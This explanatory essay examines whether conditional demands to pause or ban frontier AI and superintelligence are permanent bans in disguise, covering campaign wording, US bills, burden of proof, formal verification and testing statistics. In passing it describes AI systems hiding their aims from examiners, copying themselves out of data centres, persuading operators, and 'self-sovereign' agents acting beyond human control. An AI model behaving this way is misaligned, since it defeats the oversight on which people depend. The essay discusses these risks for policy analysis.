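# Are conditional AI pause demands permanent bans in disguise?

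## What do conditional pause campaigns ask for, and what are they accused of?

Since 2023, several campaigns have asked governments or AI companies to stop building the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. The campaigners mostly call this a pause. Critics reply that nobody will ever be able to show this, so the pause would never end and would amount to a permanent ban. How far the critics are right depends on the exact wording of each demand, which varies more than the word "pause" suggests.

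The best-known demand is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published in October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until two conditions were met. One is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the other is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, uses a slightly lower threshold of AI that beats all humans at "most" such tasks.

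The first signatories were hundreds of people with little else in common. They included the leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. They interpreted the sentence differently. Bengio wrote of advancing safely toward superintelligence once scientists have worked out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry described superintelligence as "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control, which makes the first condition unlikely ever to be met. Russell said the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said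 in the same press release that experts "want to ban it".

The ban is "not lifted before" the two conditions hold, which makes them necessary. Strictly read, no signatory promises to support lifting the ban once they do hold, though most readers will take that as implied. The scientists must also agree that development "will be done" safely, which requires a forecast of how actual builders will behave as well as agreement that a safe design exists.

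Two and a half years earlier, the same institute had asked for much less. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and "for at least 6 months". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days, stressed that the pause would affect a very small number of developers, leave products already on the market alone, and could work through a simple cap on the computation used in a training run. The institute hoped that competing companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It also listed six wider governance measures and conceded that these would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Even this narrower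 request had no fixed end, since six months was a minimum and the government moratorium had no stated length. No laboratory took up the call, and the six months ran out that September.

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began protesting outside OpenAI in May 2023, proposes a ban whose scope falls between the other two and whose standard for safety is the strictest. PauseAI's *FAQ* asks governments to forbid general-purpose AI stronger than today's, enforced by an international treaty, until developers know how to make it "provably safe" and the public has democratic control over it. Almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal, because the ban covers only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, though that is still far broader than a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI does not consider current models an existential threat and expects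 that most of the next ones will not be either, but it wants to stop anyway because nobody knows how soon a dangerous one will arrive. Campaigners and critics have argued over the word "provably", which sets a stricter standard than "consensus", since engineers can agree that a bridge is safe without a mathematical proof.

These demands fall into different legal types. A fixed-term pause expires on a set date unless someone renews it. A conditional prohibition is a ban that takes effect immediately and stays in force until a stated requirement, its exit condition, is met. A permanent ban has no exit condition and no expiry date. The 2023 letter comes nearest to a fixed-term pause, while PauseAI and the 2025 signatories want conditional prohibitions. If no one acts, a fixed-term pause lapses, but the other two continue. A conditional prohibition whose exit condition is never met has the same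 effect as a permanent ban, whatever its supporters intended, so the accusation is about more than terminology.

### Two meanings of "conditional pause"

The phrase "conditional pause" causes trouble of its own, because writers on AI policy use it for two different arrangements.

In one of them, the condition determines when the pause starts. Developers carry on until an agreed danger sign, called a trigger condition, appears. For instance, a model might pass a test of whether it can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Developers then stop, and they resume only after showing that they have the risk under control. Several companies have promised something of this kind, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected their promises in an announcement of September 2026. Meta had said that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development"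 if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Sanders complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

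In the other arrangement, the ban starts immediately, without requiring any sign of danger, and ends when there is evidence of safety. PauseAI and the 2025 statement call for this kind of conditional prohibition.

A person can favour a pause with a trigger and reject an immediate ban, or the reverse. A pause with a trigger doesn't require anyone to give up what they are doing today, which makes it easier to agree on, and it lets safety researchers study stronger models in the meantime. Its weakness is that the warning sign may come too late, or the people running the test may miss it. Once the pause begins, somebody also has to decide what evidence is good enough to start again, so the critics' question then applies to it as much as to an immediate ban.

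### What would lift the bans before Congress?

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 openly seeks a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that day that Sanders asked for a pause on advanced AI development and "a permanent BAN on superintelligence". The sponsors had not yet released the full text, but they have since. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced the companion bill in the House a day later. Their joint release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, points readers to the bill text and a section-by-section summary.

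The pause and the ban end in different ways. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such systems, or deploy those not yet released. It would end once the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. These conditions are administrative, and nobody would have to show that advanced AI is safe before the pause ended. Developers would have to show that later, for each model, because advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

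The sponsors give no conditions for ending the ban on superintelligence. None appear in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, or in the release of 23 September. Under both documents, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the prohibition would take a new act of Congress.

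How much a permanent ban forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors' documents define it in two ways. The one-page summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That could arguably cover AI at roughly human level, and OpenAI's president suggested on the day of the announcement that his company's new model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The 23 September release uses a narrower definition, AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, and The Standard describes the House bill in similar terms. Both of the sponsors' documents also include any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs otherwise.

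The bill has not become law. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In September, the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Casar renewed his call for the ban at the end of November.

An earlier Sanders bill does say how its moratorium would end, though the terms are unusual. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in promoting it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, until Congress passed one or more further laws. Those laws would have to make the federal government review AI products before release, so that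 they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. They would have to ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidy, create union jobs, and have the consent of the communities around them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

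Under the last requirement, the moratorium would end only if Congress voted to end it, even if all the conditions had been met. Congress can repeal any statute whenever it has the votes, and one Congress cannot bind the next to a list of conditions, so a future majority could also end the moratorium before any of them were met. Legally, a permanent ban would last just as long, because it too would remain until Congress repealed it. By listing conditions, the sponsors show the public what they want in return for lifting the moratorium, which has political weight but would not end the moratorium by itself. The pause in the September bill, by contrast, would end without another vote.

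### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

"Safe and effective" is close to the test that American law applies to new medicines, which illustrates how a burden of proof works. A company must give the regulator evidence from trials before it can sell a new drug. If some patients in the trials improved, a few fell ill, and nobody can tell why, the drug stays off the market. The regulator does not have to show that the drug is harmful, because the company carries the burden of proof, and whoever carries that burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the burden were reversed, the company could sell the drug on the same evidence until someone showed that it was harmful.

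PauseAI and the signatories of the 2025 statement put the burden of proof on those who want to build. A pause with a trigger lets developers continue in cases of doubt until the danger sign appears, and then shifts the burden to them. Because there is little evidence either way about future AI systems, the choice of who bears the burden may affect the outcome more than the evidence does, and much of the dispute over pauses is about that choice.

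### Three accusations in one

Some of the people who call conditional demands a hidden ban are accelerationists, who hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible with few or no restrictions. Others are sympathetic critics, who take severe risks from AI seriously but object to a conditional prohibition. Both groups often treat three separate claims as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

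The charge of bad faith is that campaigners want a permanent ban and chose the condition to hide it. Findings about AI safety can't confirm or refute a claim about motive, so the evidence has to come from the campaigners: what they say to their own supporters, whether they have described results that would satisfy them, and how they respond when someone offers to meet their terms. Public association proves little by itself, since Bengio and Fry signed the same sentence with different hopes for it. Sanders quoted the 2025 statement, including both conditions, in the findings of his March bill, and six months later proposed a ban on superintelligence with no conditions. A critic can take that as a sign of where the demand leads, though a campaigner can answer that a politician who wanted a permanent ban asked for one openly.

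The charge that a pause's condition is unreachable does not depend on campaigners' motives, since a sincere campaigner may have set a test that nobody can pass. The relevant evidence is technical and concerns what anyone can show about a system more capable than its examiners, and whether researchers can do the work needed to show it while the ban is in force. The condition's wording also matters, because a broad consensus might be achievable where proof is not. Some of the strongest support for the critics' premise comes from people who want tougher rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued against Amodei's November proposals because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, as Common Dreams reported. The two sides can agree about what researchers are able to show today and still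 disagree about whether the charge is true, because that depends on whether this gap in knowledge is temporary, which would be a reason to wait, or permanent, which would make the wait endless.

The charge of drift accepts that campaigners are honest and that the condition could be met, but holds that politics would keep the pause in force anyway. The obvious evidence is what happened to past moratoria on other technologies, as well as who has the power to lift a given ban and what they would gain or lose by doing so. Leicht, who works on international AI policy and accepts that the risks need handling, supplies part of the argument in *Press Play To Continue*, written in response to the data-centre bill. He argues that any pause that could pass would need a coalition worried about jobs, concentrated wealth and the environment as well as catastrophe, and that in the negotiations the safety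 advocates "will not be the most powerful in the room". His main fear is that America would stop alone and development would regroup abroad, not that a ban would never end. But the people who write the terms of a pause also set the conditions for ending it. Under the data-centre bill, showing that AI is safe would not be enough, because electricity prices, union labour and the distribution of wealth would also have to be settled.

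The pause in the September bill ends when a department is fully staffed and has issued its rules. A Senate that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, but it could also end early if an administration in a hurry filled the posts within months and published weak rules.

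## Who makes the charge, and is there evidence that campaigners really want a permanent ban?

Prominent opponents of a pause rarely say outright that campaigners are hiding a permanent ban. Most either call the demand a ban without mentioning the conditions for lifting it, or argue that no pause could work. Critics who share some of the campaigners' fears have made more careful versions of the charge, mostly about the condition or the effects of enforcing it rather than anyone's motives.

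### Opponents of any pause

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI when the Statement on Superintelligence came out in October 2025, called it a "Stop AI" letter. He had earlier been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he left the government at the end of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had signed the statement, reported and disagreed with Krishnan's remark in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, his survey of the first reactions.

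Krishnan's label, "Stop AI", concerns how much the ban would cover, not how long it would last. No superintelligent system existed when the signatories called for their ban, and Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan doesn't expect even human-level AI any time soon. If Krishnan is right, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years. The label is fair only if regulators had to draw the line well below superintelligence to be sure of preventing it. They might have to, but the label doesn't show that they would.

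Mowshowitz traces some of the hostility to the open letter of March 2023, which he declined to sign. He complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted that pause. Opponents were already calling the pause a ban at the time, although the Future of Life Institute had asked for as little as six months. Thierer (2023), in *On Pausing AI*, recommended a discussion between Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two well-known AI scientists who opposed the letter. According to Thierer, they thought a pause would be a mistake, especially "in the form of a governmental ban", but accepted rules for particular risky uses.

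Daniel Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument against the 2025 statement. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises his article in The Dispatch. He believes that a prohibition would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security. Any ban would bring these harms, and they would grow the longer it lasted, so his argument doesn't depend on campaigners hiding anything. He would rather have governments audit high-risk systems and track incidents.

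*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an accelerationist essay in the online magazine Mindplex, appeared three days after the statement. The writer quotes both exit conditions in full but still calls the demand an "outright prohibition". He regards creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's cosmic duty and says this obliges him to oppose any ban on the research, so no rewording of the conditions would win him over. He also thinks a Western ban would fail to achieve its own aims, because he expects it to push the work to China, rogue states and criminals.

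Two critics from 2026 focus on that kind of failure. On 4 June, Anthropic posted that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, replied that every government and computer company would have to comply, that the powerful ones would have strong reasons to cheat, and that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing. It also wondered whether Anthropic sincerely wanted outside advice, which is a narrower suspicion than a hidden ban. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* compares a pause to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Five recognised states had the bomb when that treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired it since. These critics expect a pause to collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that it would last forever. Both fears could come true only if law-abiding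 countries kept the ban while others ignored it.

The accusation of bad faith appears most plainly in an anonymous comment under Mowshowitz's post. The commenter asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions, and concluded that the demand "looks like an excuse" to suppress AI "more or less forever". The commenter infers a motive from how hard the conditions are to meet, but that inference works only if the campaigners also believe that nobody can meet them.

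The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some super PACs, which can spend without limit on American elections, accuse AI safety advocates of a different aim, promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The groups' backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. The suspicion has some basis, because two major donors to the safety movement, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. The accusation is hard to reconcile with a hidden plan for a permanent ban, since a ban on more capable AI would hurt Anthropic as much as its rivals.

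### Critics who take the risk seriously

Dean Ball, the main writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, led the early pushback against the statement, and Krishnan was endorsing his argument. Ball is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI and is not an accelerationist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a personal essay in which he imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Ball also signed a letter in July 2026 supporting work on ways to slow frontier development if the world ever needs to.

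Ball's complaint about the 2025 statement is nearly the reverse of the bad-faith charge. He said he "would have remained silent" if the signatories had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried by the exit condition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how safety research would continue under such a ban. He would have let an openly permanent ban pass as an expression of values, but he saw a conditional one as a policy that somebody might try to carry out.

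Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that he was surprised, because he had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. Kokotajlo was only guessing about the drafters, but if he guessed right, some of them might have been content with no exit condition. A critic could call that insincere, but it would still be an ordinary political compromise, in which people who wanted different things agreed on a sentence they could all sign.

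In a September 2023 debate on pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised another worry about permanence. She doubted that anyone could establish a global pause that achieved its goals, and added in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". Her worry was that the government enforcing the pause might never go away. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who argued that a pause meant to be short could become indefinite, which is the charge of drift. Neither argument assumes that campaigners secretly want a permanent ban.

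### Have campaigners asked for a ban that lasts for ever?

At least one supporter of a moratorium, David Manheim, has said he wants it to lead to indefinite restrictions on dangerous AI. He wrote this in a 2023 reply to Barnett, where he also said he wanted continued oversight of any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe, forever".

This looks like a confession only when taken alone, because Manheim went on to say that he wanted developers to build safe, effectively superhuman systems once anyone knew how. He wanted the requirement to show safety to be permanent. The burden of proof in American drug law has no end date either, and new medicines still reach the market every year.

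Manheim's own essay in the debate, *What's in a Pause?* (2023), supports this reading. He wrote that the moratorium on each dangerous type of model would be indefinite but "would not permanently ban all future AI technologies". Safety experts would help run the system and relax the rules in one area after another as they agreed that certain kinds of AI were safe. He would also leave existing systems in use and exempt safety research that did not involve building dangerous systems. He said he could not yet support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, partly because none had clear criteria. A critic can fairly object that "provably" might put his standard out of reach for good, but that objection is to the test rather than his motives.

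The word "indefinite" causes similar confusion. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide". He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with today's knowledge. Like every conditional prohibition, an indefinite moratorium has no set end date, but campaigners who use the word can expect people to hear "permanent".

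Some signatories of the 2025 statement do seem to want a permanent ban. In Hardin's press release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", as well as dangerous. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought it unnecessary. Evidence that people could control superintelligence would address the worry about danger, but it might not persuade someone who thinks building it is immoral or pointless.

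Others plainly mean "not yet". Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote that nobody should unleash such a technology "until and unless" its developers know it cannot escape human control. Mowshowitz put "For Now" in the title of his post. He doesn't think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but he would accept some risk if it were far lower than today's.

Harsh language doesn't reliably show which group a person belongs to. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that governments should prevent superintelligence "outright". In the next sentence he explains that he signed the 2025 statement, and he repeats both of its exit conditions. He apparently thinks those conditions are compatible with preventing superintelligence "outright".

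Some of the coalition lean towards "never" and others towards "not yet", but this is poor evidence of concealment, because those who lean towards "never" said so in the campaign's own press release. The mixture is more relevant to the charge of drift. If scientists agreed one day that superintelligence was safe, Moore and Harari could still urge the public to reject it, openly and within the terms of the statement. If they succeeded, the second condition, strong public buy-in, would not be met and the ban would stay.

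Campaigners often defend themselves by pointing to the AI they do want. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, stressed in the same release that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine. This is a good answer to Krishnan's "Stop AI" label but a weak one to the charge of bad faith, since a person could welcome medical AI and still want superintelligence banned forever. Moore and Harari cite the value of narrower tools as a reason nobody needs superintelligence.

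### What would a sincere campaign do differently?

Since campaigners' words can be read both ways, their conduct may be a better guide. Sincere campaigners have good reason to publish a test, because they want somebody to pass it, while those who secretly wanted a permanent ban would worry that a developer might. Sincere campaigners could also accept letting one kind of system through once its makers had shown that it was safe, while the rest stayed banned. Someone who wanted a permanent ban would fear that each approval would set a precedent. Sincere campaigners would also welcome research that might satisfy their condition, and would name a judge outside the campaign with the power to decide that it has been met.

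These signs can mislead. A campaigner who was certain that no superintelligence could ever pass a test could publish one and appoint a judge without risk. A sincere campaign may have no test because its members agree on the aim but have not yet worked out the details. According to Mowshowitz, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute offered that defence when Ball pressed him, arguing that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

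The Future of Life Institute does fairly well by these signs, largely because of what Tegmark said after the launch. The statement's only test is "broad scientific consensus", and it names no judge. Tegmark supplied a fuller test and a judge in a late 2025 debate with Ball, which the podcast The Cognitive Revolution carried as *Superintelligence*. Under his proposal, companies would have to give evidence of harms and benefits to independent experts with no money at stake, and a company that failed to convince them would be told to "come back when you can". Ball observed that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed. Because the experts would consider each system separately, they could approve some and refuse others.

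Tegmark also does research that might help meet the condition. His group at MIT has worked on training AI models whose inner workings are easier to understand. This is better evidence of what he wants than a remark in a debate, because the research takes him years of work.

Tegmark described a licensing system when Ball questioned him, but told the press that experts "want to ban it". This difference is a poor reason to suspect a hidden ban, because someone hiding one would use the milder word in public and keep the harsher one for supporters. The signatories openly call for a "prohibition", so they could only be concealing how long they want it to last. A more reasonable objection is that Tegmark's remarks don't bind the institute, and that people who signed a one-sentence statement did not thereby endorse his licensing scheme.

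PauseAI's published condition includes the strict "provably safe" standard. According to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki on the movement, PauseAI's proposal pairs an international treaty with an AI safety agency, which could judge whether the standard had been met. The standard itself is more doubtful, because no developer knows how to meet it. An insincere campaigner might choose such a standard, but so might a sincere one who believed that a single mistake could kill everybody, so its strictness is a poor guide to PauseAI's motives.

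*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the London campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions to keep AI in check. Researchers would then develop transformative AI under human control. A group that wanted nothing beyond today's AI would have had no reason to include that last stage, although AI under human control might stop well short of superintelligence.

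MIRI is the hardest of the four to judge. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented a treaty based on MIRI's research, partly on the grounds that people need time to learn how to develop AI safely. An international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs, so there would be an institution that could judge whether the condition for lifting the ban had been met. But the treaty would also restrict research. An insincere campaigner could want this so that nobody ever met the condition, while a sincere one could want it because discoveries about how AI models work can also show developers how to make them more powerful. One could tell these motives apart by checking which safety research the treaty allows and whether MIRI would support it.

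MIRI's pessimism isn't a sign of bad faith. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, predict extinction from a superintelligence built on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". That allows for a better understanding later, however distant they think it is. Soares also signed the 2025 statement, explaining that he would have worded it differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

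The most revealing test would be for a developer to bring one of these groups a superintelligent system and serious evidence that it is safe. No developer has done this, so nobody can yet observe whether the groups would examine the evidence or set new conditions.

### Would a hidden motive make the condition unfair?

If a private letter surfaced in which a leading signatory admitted to wanting superintelligence banned forever, the campaign would deservedly suffer. But the letter would not be evidence of whether scientists could one day agree that superintelligence was safe, or whether it is reasonable to make developers wait until they do.

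A man who hates noise might ask his council to keep a nightclub closed until it has a second fire exit, while privately hoping the owner can't afford one. His demand is still fair if one exit is too few for the crowd. His neighbour, who loves dancing, might sincerely ask for a guarantee that no fire will ever start. No owner could give that guarantee, so her demand would keep the club closed permanently.

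The same reasoning applies to the critics. Ball works for a company that a ban would restrict, and Krishnan came to government from a venture capital firm, but neither fact weakens their arguments about the condition. The statement had more than 32,000 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote about it. The signatories have no single motive, and they would not decide when to lift the ban.

Campaigners' motives matter when the condition for ending a ban is vague. "Strong public buy-in" has no agreed measure, so anyone who wants a permanent ban can respond to a favourable poll by asking for a larger majority or a different question. If the condition were a measured failure rate, checked by an independent body, campaigners' motives would have much less influence over when the ban ended. Critics who distrust the campaigners would therefore gain more from pressing them for a more precise condition than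 from proving what they secretly want.

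## Could a superintelligent system ever be shown to be safe?

Critics who call the condition unreachable argue that campaigners will keep the ban until somebody proves that superintelligence is safe, and that nobody can prove this about a system that is cleverer than its examiners and may be hiding its aims from them. They conclude that the ban will never end. The conclusion follows from the two claims, but whether each claim is true depends on what "prove" means.

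In the strictest sense, proving a system safe means showing mathematically that it cannot do certain things. Engineers and regulators usually settle for less. They may want a figure for the risk, such as less than one serious accident every 10,000 years, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Or they may ask experts whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

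If mathematical proof of safety were shown to be impossible, that would be a strong argument against PauseAI's "provably safe" requirement, but a much weaker one against the 2025 statement's requirement of "broad scientific consensus."

### What would a mathematical proof involve?

Some AI researchers think a mathematical proof of safety is possible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called such proofs the only path to powerful AI that people could be sure of controlling. They start from the fact that finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check it line by line. Even a superintelligence cannot produce a valid proof of something false. People could therefore use programs from an AI they did not trust, as long as they trusted the checker.

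Under their plan, an AI would first work out how to do some useful task. People would then write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program for that task must and must not do. The AI would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Computer chips would run a program only after checking that its proof was valid. Drones and the machines that make DNA to order would be subject to the same checks, so a terrorist with a powerful AI still couldn't get them to work for him.

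If this worked, it would defeat the argument about hidden aims, because an AI's aims would make no difference to what the chips would run. But Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the approved programs would not be neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, because neural networks are too messy inside to verify. A network's skills would have to be rewritten as ordinary code, probably by another AI, and some skills may be lost. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program the steering of a rocket but not the way she recognises her own mother. The rewritten system might be provably safe partly because it was no longer superintelligent, and the ban on superintelligence would then remain in place.

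Proofs about software are possible in principle. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, rules out a single procedure that could decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. But programmers can still write a particular program in a form that is easy to verify. They have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, although it took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort".

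The specification is a harder problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), by a group of 17 that included Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell, describes what a full guarantee would need. It requires a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change the world. A verifier then shows that the AI keeps to the specification if the world model is right. To guarantee that an AI never does anything likely to harm a person, its builders would need formal definitions of "harm" and "cause" and a model that could predict who would get hurt. The group admits that neither word is easy to define formally in general, but it cites some attempts and suggests that narrower definitions can work in particular settings.

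Harm is hard to define because many acceptable acts hurt someone. Surgeons cut people open, teachers fail students, and new companies put old ones out of business. A definition that forbade all of this would leave a superintelligence with very little it could do. One that allowed it would have to state exactly where the exceptions ended, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding cases nobody had thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and proposed starting with simpler goals, such as a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

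The world model may also be incomplete. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof based on today's physics might stop applying when physicists revised their theories. A superintelligence is the system most likely to discover something that its builders left out of the model. Where possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would build the model to include more effects than the AI could really have. They would also accept probabilities in place of certainty, and their definition of a guarantee includes an upper limit on the chance of harm. So "provably" safe need not mean zero risk, even to researchers who work on provable safety. PauseAI could adopt their meaning without changing its wording.

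By 2026, finding proofs of safety looks like a smaller obstacle than defining what they must prove. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the programs and the proofs, and expected AI to take over both. They pointed to a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection the year before. AI systems now write machine-checked mathematics at scale. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. But Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly enough for everyone to know what a proof had to show, and nobody has defined "harmless" that exactly. A better theorem-prover won't help much with this, because what people should count as harm is not a mathematical question.

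Proof may still help with parts of the problem, such as showing that nobody can copy a model out of a data centre without the right key. Such a guarantee would reduce the risk from a superintelligence without showing that it was safe. The system could still do harm through the outputs its builders allowed, for instance by persuading its operators to do something foolish.

### Do regulators ask anyone to prove a negative?

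In his November 2025 debate with Tegmark, Ball pointed out that most systems of advance approval do not "require you to prove a negative" (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). His example was an aircraft maker, which has to establish positive facts about the parts, such as that the metal in the turbine blades meets a technical standard, rather than prove that the plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write a list of such facts for a system that can do almost anything.

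Tegmark agreed with Ball about aircraft and thought this helped his own case. He said a government wants to know how many hours a plane flies, on average, before something fails, and leaves the choice of alloys to the company. Similarly, a drug company has to measure how many patients suffer each side effect. Tegmark also said a company needs a calculation putting the risk of a meltdown below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear reactor. Ball replied that the reality was "considerably more complicated" because informal guidelines push companies towards some designs and away from others.

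Neither man thought that safety normally requires proof. If an aircraft maker doesn't have to prove a negative, there is no reason to assume that the builder of a superintelligence would have to. Ball said he would be open, depending on the details, to working out what guarantees AI companies should give about tests of their models. His objection about generality is more serious. Engineers can set standards for the parts of an aircraft because they know what each part does and how it fails, but nobody yet knows this about the parts of a large neural network.

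### How many tests would it take?

Tegmark's approach requires a number, and the simplest way to get one is to test the system many times and count the failures. (Ball adds that someone has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence before anyone can test it.) If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability p, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take as an upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 300 clean trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

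Showing that a system rarely fails can take more testing than it may seem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without an intervention. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below that level, the car would have to drive about three million miles without one.

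Thirty thousand tests are not many for software, but a failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks is not very safe. A model that did a billion tasks a year would fail 100,000 times at that rate. If any failure could be a catastrophe, and the acceptable risk of catastrophe was one in 10,000 per year, the failure rate would have to be below one in ten trillion tasks. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30 trillion tests without a failure.

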